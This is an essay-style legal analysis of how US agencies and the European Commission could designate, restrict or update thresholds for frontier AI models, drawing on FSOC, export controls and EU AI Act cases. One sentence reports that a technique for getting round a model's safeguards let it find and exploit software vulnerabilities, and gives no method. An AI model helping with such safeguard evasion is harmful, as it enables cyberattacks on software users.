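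Suppose Congress had instead covered "models the Secretary determines could pose a threat to national security or public safety". This is close to the wording of section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, under which FSOC designated MetLife. Because Congress gave the determination to the Secretary, the judge would review it under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard rather than decide afresh whether the model could pose a threat.

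The court would still decide what counts as a "model", whether an embarrassing but harmless chatbot could be a "threat" to public safety, and how much possibility "could" requires. Collyer divided the questions between court and agency in much the same way in the MetLife case.

The wording "the Secretary determines" therefore makes a forecast easier to defend in court, but the agency still has to make one. An agency with the broader clause could still lose if its record contained as little evidence about likelihood as FSOC's did.

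### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The agency decided that for carbon dioxide the best system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas and renewables. Six justices rejected the plan. They were suspicious because the agency had found a power to restructure the electricity industry in a seldom-used provision of an old law, and because Congress had declined to enact similar schemes. Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress had used broad words so that the agency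 could respond to new problems.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate ... importation" during an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the power to regulate importation under IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

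Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined its sections on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

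An agency would probably defend an AI designation on national security grounds, but that might not exempt it from the major questions doctrine. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, quotes Roberts as writing that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", and that a connection to foreign affairs does not rule out the doctrine. Only three justices signed those sections of his tariff opinion, so lower courts are not bound by them. The doctrine itself has wider support. *West Virginia* remains a precedent, and the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, counts four opinions in the tariff case that embrace the doctrine in some form.

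The justices also disagree about what the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects the separation of powers, so an agency can lose even if it has the better reading of an unclear statute. Barrett doubts that judges have the authority to reject the better reading. According to Lawfare, she treats the importance of a power as part of the context for finding a statute's most natural meaning. A statute that explicitly authorized AI designations would satisfy either version. An agency that relied on an older statute would have a better chance under Barrett's.

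### The powers that exist now

Until Congress enacts such a statute, an agency has to look for authority in older laws. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, ranked as most promising the Defense Production Act, export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. It also expected that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would need new legislation, and events since then have mostly supported these assessments.

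In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report their training runs, security measures and safety tests to the government. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The order also had a broader definition based on dangerous capabilities, which included models whose developers had added safeguards. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and no court ruled on whether the Act authorized it.

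The Act would be a poor basis for anything more than reporting. It lets the president subsidise production, collect information about industry and direct companies to prioritise defence contracts. Ball and Frazier (2026) note in *Kicking the Tires* that the information power is in a part of the Act meant mainly to help administer the rest, and they doubt that it covers even compulsory vetting of models. Requiring a developer to reduce a model's risks would go further still.

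On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that, under export controls, it needed a licence before any foreign person could access its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Maldonado (2026) writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that Commerce acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let the model find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and worked on other models too.

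Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department claimed authority under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

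The second source covers far less than the letter did, because the letter reached foreigners of every nationality. Both sources also depend on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because foreign users send a prompt and get an answer back but never see the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or source code. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is generally not an export.

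Commerce's best reply is that access might still leak the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review answers this by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet Commerce's rules exclude finished programs from "deemed exports", the category that covers releases to foreigners inside the United States. The analogy is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

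The government also has a case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" but found the facts murky. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that the Commerce Department can't currently regulate remote access, because a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it that power. But a bill that Congress hasn't passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

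The courts never settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government then withdrew the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its case in early July. A future challenge would be harder than an ordinary APA case because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from APA review. A developer would generally have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, not just that its reasoning was weak. This makes export controls attractive to an agency with little evidence to support its decision.

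**Emergency powers.** IEEPA was an awkward fit even before the tariff ruling. It concerns foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest, so it does not obviously reach an American company serving American customers. Its Berman Amendment also stops the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a developer would argue that this covers a model's answers. Blocking a named foreign user is easier to defend, because the Treasury has already used IEEPA to bar some cloud services to Russia. Using it to impose safety duties on a model within the US would face the same objection that defeated the tariffs.

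The government has also created a label that carries no compulsory duties. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order creates no mandatory licensing requirement.

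Because this label imposes no duties, it needs little legal authority, and a developer would struggle to find anything to challenge. Critics think developers still face real pressure. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge in court.

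### Is designation a major power?

Supporters of a designation power can argue that it is ordinary regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals and reviews new ones before anyone manufactures them, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated companies far larger than most AI developers. A designation applies to one model at a time. If it only requires testing and incident reports, it costs little compared with training the model.

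Opponents can point out that these agencies had statutes written for that purpose. Deciding which AI models may operate freely affects the developers, every business that builds on the models, and competition between countries. The order against Anthropic cut off customers worldwide from two models in a single evening. The Institute for Law & AI considers it plausible that choosing which systems count as "frontier" would be a major question.

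The answer probably depends on what the label triggers and where the agency found the power to apply it. A court would find it hard to see a reporting duty as a transformation of the economy, but a power to block the release of any advanced model looks a lot like the claims of authority that failed in 2022 and 2026. If Congress expressly let an agency designate AI models by statute, the agency would have clear authorization, however major the question.

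Even then, the agency could face legal problems later. The institute imagines a licensing statute that lets Commerce define and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. Commerce uses a computation threshold for ten years, until somebody invents a way to train very capable models cheaply. Commerce then adds a capability test, which extends licensing to a large new group of products. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had not clearly approved the expansion, despite the statute's broad wording.

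### Nondelegation and the drafting of a statute

Drafters therefore have reason to make the power broad, but the Constitution limits how broad it can be. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency, but it can give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle is 1935.

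Several justices had wanted a stricter test, but the Court declined to adopt one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission charge telephone companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, without capping the amount. The challengers argued that a power to raise money needed a numerical limit. Kagan wrote for a six-justice majority that Congress had done enough by making clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

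This is good news for an AI statute, which could hardly fix a numerical limit on danger. The amount of guidance that Congress must give still grows with the power it grants, so a clause that covered any model that "could pose a threat", without naming a threat to what, would take an unnecessary risk. Naming the harms costs little. A clause along these lines would address most of the problems above:

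> The Secretary may by order designate a general-purpose AI model if the Secretary determines that its capabilities could materially contribute to mass casualties, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of human control over the model. The Secretary may define "general-purpose AI model" by rule, and may set and revise criteria for identifying models for review, using training computation, measured capabilities or any other technical measure. The developer of a designated model shall test it for these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

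The phrase "the Secretary determines" gives the Secretary discretion over the forecast, and the list of harms gives the court a limit to enforce. The phrase "any other technical measure" answers the institute's example because Congress would have approved a move away from computation in advance. Congress states the duties itself, so the agency cannot later claim that designation includes an implied power to stop a release. If Congress wants the agency to have that power, it should grant it in a separate sentence and set the conditions.

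Some proposals already include such conditions. One in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, would put the burden of proof on the government, require an independently validated finding and a written determination, and let orders lapse if officials miss their deadlines. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It describes two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

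Congress should also state in the statute whether the agency must estimate how likely the harm is, or may assume that someone will try to misuse the model and examine what follows. It should state, too, whether a developer's safeguards count when the agency decides to designate. FSOC and MetLife spent years arguing over similar questions about the word "could" and about collateral. After *Loper Bright*, if the statute doesn't settle these points, the agency can't count on a court to accept its answer.

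## Setting and changing the threshold by delegated act in the EU

The EU legislature set the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act but expected it to go out of date, so it let the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. This is much quicker than passing a new law, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of member state ministers. A court can annul a delegated act if the Commission changes something that the legislature did not let it change or had no right to delegate.

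### What the Commission may change

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to "amend the thresholds" in the first two paragraphs of that article and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". It must do so when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make a change necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". Article 52(4) also allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models, by "specifying and updating" those criteria.

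Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts appointed by the member states before it adopts a delegated act. The Commission then sends the act to Parliament and the Council. Neither can amend it, but either can block it by objecting within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. Under Article 290 TFEU, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

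The powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either institution can revoke them at any time, though delegated acts already in force stay valid.

The EU legislature amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, and it did not change Annex XIII. It amended Article 97 only to add delegated powers on other subjects, so the conditions for changing the threshold are the same as before.

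Under one of its new powers, the Commission may limit some requirements for products that other EU laws already cover, but only if it does not reduce the level of protection. Article 51(3) contains no such condition, so nobody can challenge a higher threshold merely because fewer models would have safety duties.

### The limit in Article 290

Article 290 reserves the "essential elements" of an area for the legislature. It also requires the legislature to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates. The legislature therefore can't delegate an essential element, even expressly.

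The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards stop, board and search ships, arrest the people on them and take them to a country outside the EU. The Council treated the rules as a supplement to the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's general law on border control, but Parliament argued that they required a new law.

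The Court of Justice agreed with Parliament. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, and that courts must decide this from objective factors, taking the particular field into account. The patrol rules were essential because adopting them required weighing conflicting interests, and because the guards' powers interfered with fundamental rights seriously enough to need the legislature's involvement. The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts.

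Under this test, the essential elements of the AI Act's scheme probably include the decision to put extra duties on the most capable models, the definition of systemic risk and the duties themselves. It is less clear whether the 10^25 figure is also essential.

The other important case, *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14, 2016), concerns the difference between amending a law and supplementing it. The Commission had power to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities in a law on transport, energy and telecoms networks, and it did so by inserting a new part into an annex of that law. The Court held that a power to detail is a power to supplement, which means adding detail to a law while complying with all of its existing text. Only a power to amend lets the Commission modify or repeal what the legislature wrote. The Commission should have used a separate act, so that readers could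 see which rules came from the legislature.

Article 51(3) uses both verbs. The Commission can amend the thresholds, but it can only supplement benchmarks and indicators.

### Car emissions, vacuum cleaners and user counts

EU law caps the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that a new diesel car may emit at 80 milligrams per kilometre. Cars that met this limit in the laboratory often emitted far more on the road, so the Commission introduced an on-road test. In 2016 it allowed cars to emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre in that test at first and 120 later, which is 2.1 and 1.5 times the limit. It argued that portable measuring equipment is less precise and that manufacturers needed time to adapt.

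The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued the Commission. In *Ville de Paris v Commission* (T-339/16, 2018), the General Court held that the NOx limit was an essential element of the law. The Commission had power over how to test cars, and it had used that power to change the limit in practice, even though the legislation still set it at 80 mg/km. In 2022 the Court of Justice set this judgment aside (C-177/19 P) because the cities had no right to sue. The Commission's rules didn't prevent them from restricting traffic, so they didn't directly affect the cities' legal position. The Court didn't decide whether the Commission had acted within its powers. Lawyers can still cite the General Court's reasoning, but it has no formal authority.

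Dyson's case about vacuum cleaners shows that the Commission can also err in how it measures something. The Commission had based an energy label on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that this favoured machines with bags, which lose suction as they fill. The legislature had required information about energy consumption "during use". On appeal (C-44/16 P, 2017), the Court of Justice treated that requirement as an essential element, so the Commission had to test cleaners in conditions as close as possible to actual use, with a partly filled container, provided that the results were scientifically valid. When the case returned to the General Court (T-544/13 RENV, 2018), that court annulled the labelling regulation because the Commission had not shown that the available test with a filled container was unreliable.

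Meta and TikTok won their challenges to fees under the Digital Services Act because the Commission set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The Commission charges the largest online platforms an annual fee based on their average monthly users. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it adopted a delegated regulation on these fees in March 2023, designated Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that April, and set their fees in two implementing decisions in November. The Commission put its counting method, which relied on data from outside companies, in an annex to each decision. Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated regulation but not an implementing decision, which applies a law to a particular case.

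In September 2025 the General Court annulled both decisions (T-55/24 and T-58/24). SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports in *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* that the court found the Commission should have adopted the counting method in a delegated act, because the method was "an essential and indispensable element" in determining the fee. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the Commission could fix this by amending its existing delegated regulation.

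The companies gained little in the short term. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, and it kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson called it "a purely formal correction" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The judges left open whether the outside data was a fair basis for the count (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

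The word "essential" means something different in the Meta and TikTok judgments than in Article 290. If the counting method had been essential in the Article 290 sense, only the legislature could have adopted it, and a delegated act would have been unlawful too. The General Court meant that the method was too important to be set by an implementing decision.

A developer could make a similar argument about how FLOP are counted. The Commission has explained how to count training computation in non-binding guidelines, but Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets it adopt delegated acts on measurement and calculation methods for providers' technical documentation, which includes the computation used in training. If a model passed 10^25 FLOP only because the guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, its provider could cite *Meta* and argue that a counting rule which decides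 who has safety duties needs a delegated act. The Commission would reply that the Digital Services Act required a delegated act for the fee method, while Article 53(5) is optional and concerns documentation. That reply seems better, but the Commission could avoid the argument by putting its counting rules in a delegated act.

### The debate over updating the threshold

Critics complain that the 10^25 FLOP threshold now catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that it reflected technology from two and a half years earlier.

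The other complaint is that computation has become a poor guide to capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German trade press, points out that an efficient model below the threshold could be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. Unlike the first complaint, which only supports a higher threshold, this one is a reason to use a different measure, or at least an additional one.

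France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex. MLex also reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, and a delegated act probably couldn't add a new procedure for doing so, because Article 51(3) covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators.

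The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to tell member states in September how it would do so. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. It does not appear to have published a draft delegated act since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no threshold proposal in its summary of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together member states' representatives.

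In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14, 2015), the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the legislature had set a deadline for those acts. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires an update only "when necessary", which gives the Commission a great deal of room to say that one is not yet needed.

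### Raising 10^25 to 10^26

Article 51(3) plainly covers a change to the threshold number. Anyone challenging the change would have to argue that the number is an essential element, or that the Commission changed it for a reason the article does not allow.

*Ville de Paris* is the obvious case to cite for the first argument, because the General Court rejected a factor of 2.1 there and the Commission would be using a factor of ten here. Raising the threshold tenfold would lift the presumption from a whole tier of models, including Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator cited by Digital Magazin. Deciding which companies must test their models for catastrophic misuse looks like a political choice.

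The Commission has a good answer because it had no power to change the NOx limit, whereas the legislature has expressly told it to change this threshold. The two numbers also have different legal effects. A car that emitted more than 80 milligrams broke the rule, but a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the Commission raised the threshold, a model below it that had those capabilities would still be in the class, and the Commission could still designate it individually.

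This answer gets weaker as the change gets larger. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, which would erase the legislature's distinction between ordinary models and the most capable ones. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be far less extreme.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and not all of these support raising it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may be well behind it now. To raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would need evidence that models between 10^25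 and 10^26 FLOP generally no longer match the best ones. If it justified the change mainly as a way to help European companies, an opponent could argue that it had used the power for a purpose the legislature did not intend.

A badly reasoned increase in the threshold might never reach a court. The companies it relieved of duties would have no reason to sue, and a campaign group would probably lack standing, as Paris did. The member states, Parliament and the Council can still sue, because they don't have to show that the act affects them.

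If the Commission lowered the threshold, a provider newly brought into the class could challenge the delegated act within about two months of its publication, arguing that the act directly concerned it and applied automatically. The provider could also wait until the Commission rejected its arguments about a particular model, then contest the threshold when challenging that decision.

### Replacing computation with a benchmark score

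A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Suppose the Commission replaced the FLOP figure with a benchmark score and presumed that every model above that score had high-impact capabilities.

The Commission could argue that Article 51(3) is meant to keep the thresholds in step with the state of the art, which is impossible if computation no longer tracks capability. The article refers to "thresholds" in both paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number, only a reference to high-impact capabilities, which the Commission assesses with technical tools such as benchmarks. On this reading, "threshold" means the test for entering the class, and the power to amend it includes changing the unit. *Parliament v Commission* also supports this argument, since a power to amend includes a power to repeal non-essential text.

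The stronger argument is that the Commission cannot replace the computation threshold with test scores by delegated act. In ordinary language, amending a threshold means moving it. The legislature used "amend" for thresholds and "supplement" for benchmarks, and supplementing a law does not include deleting part of it. Recital 111 also expects the Commission to supplement the computation threshold with benchmarks. The legislature had a practical reason to choose computation as well. A company can estimate it before training starts but cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the early notification that Article 52 requires would be much harder to operate with test scores.

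It would be safer for the Commission to keep a FLOP figure and adopt a separate delegated act on benchmarks for assessing whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It is unclear whether a benchmark could also create a second presumption. A presumption moves the burden of proof to the provider, and a court might see that as a new rule rather than a supplement to the existing ones.

After *Dyson*, a provider or a member state could also challenge the choice of benchmark by asking whether the Commission had tested models in conditions close to real use. Many people use models with search engines, code tools and software that lets the models work through long tasks. A test without these may understate what a model can do, much as tests with an empty container overstated how well some vacuum cleaners worked. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act does not include the words "during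 use". But recital 111 requires that thresholds and benchmarks be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that its test predicted these qualities and that different laboratories would get similar results. Courts also examine the science behind a delegated act, as they did when they annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen.

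### Adding a criterion to Annex XIII

Annex XIII has a gap on the probability of harm. The Commission might want to fill it by adding a criterion, such as a record of serious incidents or evidence that criminals already use a model.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend the list of criteria in Annex XIII, and updating a list usually includes adding items as well as removing them. The Commission could also argue that the legislature wanted it to respond to new evidence, and that a criterion about incidents would make designations more accurate without changing what systemic risk means.

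An opponent would argue that the phrase "the criteria set out in that Annex", read strictly, lets the Commission only refine the existing criteria. Other provisions expressly allow additions. Article 7(1) lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses of AI "by adding or modifying" entries, and the Digital Omnibus lets it change a different annex by "adding to the list" new codes, categories or types of AI system. The absence of "adding" from Article 52(4) therefore looks deliberate. This is a serious argument, and it is hard to predict which reading a court would choose.

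The Commission can often avoid the problem because criterion (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, already covers autonomy and tool use. A delegated act that explained how to measure autonomy would be "specifying" a criterion under any interpretation. Changing the presumption that a model with at least 10,000 business users has significant reach would probably count as "updating" a criterion.

Even if Article 52(4) allowed the Commission to add criteria, it could not add one unconnected to the Act's definition of systemic risk. For example, making a developer's nationality or annual revenue a sufficient ground for designation would change an essential element of the Act, because the Commission would then be designating models for something other than the risks of high-impact capabilities.

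The Commission might consider a new factor in an individual decision without amending Annex XIII. The annex requires it to "take into account the following criteria" and doesn't expressly exclude others. A provider would cite *Meta* to argue that a factor important enough to decide the outcome should be adopted in a delegated act, to which Parliament and the Council can object. The Commission would be safer using incidents as evidence of capability under criterion (e), or of reach under the last two criteria, than as a separate factor. Its 2026 plans list further work on the criteria among the items to set aside, so the first designations will probably rest on the original seven.

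## Publishing guidance and keeping to it

Much of what developers know about how the Commission will apply the AI Act comes from documents without legal force. For example, the 10^23 FLOP test for a general-purpose model and the position that safeguards don't count come from guidelines and published answers, not from the Act or a delegated act.

Authorities publish guidance so that dozens of officials apply statutory phrases like "could pose a threat" in the same way, and so that companies know what to expect. Guidance is also quick to issue, because a US agency can usually skip the notice and comment that the APA requires for binding rules. But once an authority has announced a method, a company can hold it to that method in court, as MetLife did with FSOC's 2012 guidance.

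### Changing course in the United States

The leading US case, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), is about swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long counted it in a broadcaster's favour if an expletive was isolated or fleeting. In 2004, after the singer Bono used one at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC said that a single use could be indecent and that earlier rulings to the contrary were "no longer good law". It then found two Fox broadcasts indecent. An appeals court rejected the FCC's reasoning, relying on earlier rulings that an agency must explain why its original reasons no longer hold and why the new rule is at least as good as the old one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that a change of policy does not in itself trigger stricter review.

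An agency does owe a fuller explanation if its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. An AI regulator could easily face both problems at once. Suppose it announced that models below a certain benchmark score cannot meaningfully help anyone make a pathogen, and a year later designated a model below that score whose developer had planned a release around the published figure. The regulator would have to explain what it had learned since and address the developer's reliance on the figure. The FCC fined nobody for the broadcasts, so Fox could not make the related argument that the agency had punished it without warning.

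An agency can also win by showing that it never changed its position. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had told applicants they probably wouldn't need long-term studies, then rejected them for lacking strong scientific evidence. The Supreme Court sided with the agency on this point because it had never committed to accepting any particular kind of evidence. But the agency had also told applicants that marketing plans were critical, then did not read them. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered.

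### FSOC's changes of position

FSOC has rewritten its designation guidance, which is in an appendix to its regulations, twice since 2012 and has proposed a third rewrite. In March 2019 it adopted a binding rule that it must seek public comment before amending or rescinding the guidance.

In December 2019, FSOC replaced the guidance that had led it to lose the MetLife case. It committed to looking first at risky activities across whole markets and asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider an individual company only if that failed, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. It would also assess how likely the company was to fall into distress. Two former heads of FSOC and two former Federal Reserve chairs estimated that a designation under these rules would take at least six years. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar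 for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC last designated a company, MetLife, in December 2014.

FSOC removed all three steps in November 2023. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) is a good model of how to change policy because it names each step being dropped and gives separate reasons for each. FSOC saw no reason to exhaust its other powers before designating a company, because Congress had not ranked them. It also argued that nobody can estimate with reasonable precision the benefit of preventing a crisis, because estimates of what past crises cost differ by trillions of dollars.

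On likelihood, FSOC repeated its argument from the MetLife litigation that the statute requires it to assume distress. It also had evidence that forecasts of distress come too late to be useful. Lehman Brothers reported $28 billion of shareholder equity on 10 September 2008 and filed for bankruptcy five days later. One commercial measure of default risk stayed below 5% for AIG until the day the Federal Reserve rescued the company. FSOC also warned that if designation implied that a company was likely to fail, creditors might rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

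FSOC still uses the word "vulnerabilities", but it now defines them as characteristics that commonly contribute to risks to financial stability, and says they are unrelated to a company's chance of distress. In a footnote, it maintains that it never promised to assess that chance, and clarifies that it will not do so, in case anyone could reasonably have read the 2012 guidance as a promise. FSOC might have won on Count IV if the MetLife designation had included a sentence like that, with reasons.

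FSOC also addressed the MetLife ruling, pointing out that MetLife had agreed in the 2018 settlement never to argue that the ruling on cost bound FSOC in later proceedings.

FSOC also moved its method for assessing risk into a separate document, the Analytic Framework. A commenter asked it to put the framework in the appendix, but FSOC refused because the framework covers every kind of financial risk, not just designations. That reason was reasonable, but the refusal left the framework outside the rule that requires public comment on changes to the appendix.

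The proposal that FSOC published in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026 would restore the three steps and put the method back in the appendix. FSOC would quantify costs and benefits where it reasonably could, using ranges if necessary. The proposal would also make the likelihood test easier to satisfy, because FSOC would not try to establish that distress is reasonably likely and would use the assessment only to judge how much good a designation would do.

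The proposal also adds a step before designation in which FSOC would tell the company or its regulators what they could do to remove the threat. The Treasury called this an "off-ramp" in its press release, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. According to *Back to the Future* (2026), a memo by the law firm Debevoise, FSOC would generally expect the company or regulators to fix the problem within 180 days. In 2023, FSOC had refused both to advise companies on how to avoid designation and to hold off on designating them because of steps they had promised but not completed.

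| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators act first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed in *MetLife* | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed as part of the benefits |
| Costs and benefits | No commitment | Benefits must justify costs | Not considered | Benefits must justify costs |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |

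The 2026 proposal is less well defended than the 2023 guidance. FSOC justifies restoring cost-benefit analysis mainly by saying that it is part of thoughtful decision-making. In the parts of the preamble on cost and likelihood, FSOC does not explain why its 2023 finding that such estimates would be useless was wrong, or respond to its own warning about runs. Under *Fox*, an agency must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings, so FSOC should address both points in the final version.

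FSOC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the revised guidance by November 2026. The comment period closed on 14 May. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting records a briefing on the comments and a promise to "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that at the next reported meeting, on 29 September, FSOC voted on its budget and the minutes. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, examined the 2023 process in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) but did not cover the proposed revisions.

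The 2023 guidance therefore still applies. A company facing designation today could not use the proposal to demand a cost-benefit analysis, and FSOC could not use it to justify ignoring the 2023 guidance.

### How guidelines bind the Commission

In the EU, a company that wants to hold the Commission to its guidelines relies on general principles of law. Equal treatment requires the Commission to treat comparable cases alike, and the protection of legitimate expectations requires it to honour precise assurances it has given.

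*Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) concerned a cartel of companies that made insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it published in 1998, after much of the conduct had taken place. The Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. It may not depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The companies still lost, because they should have foreseen that the Commission might change how it calculated fines.

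Guidelines bind the Commission but not other authorities. In *Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012), the French competition authority had fined Expedia over a joint venture with the French state railway. Expedia argued that the companies' market shares were too small for the Commission to act under its own published notice. The Court held that the notice limited the Commission's discretion but did not bind national authorities or courts.

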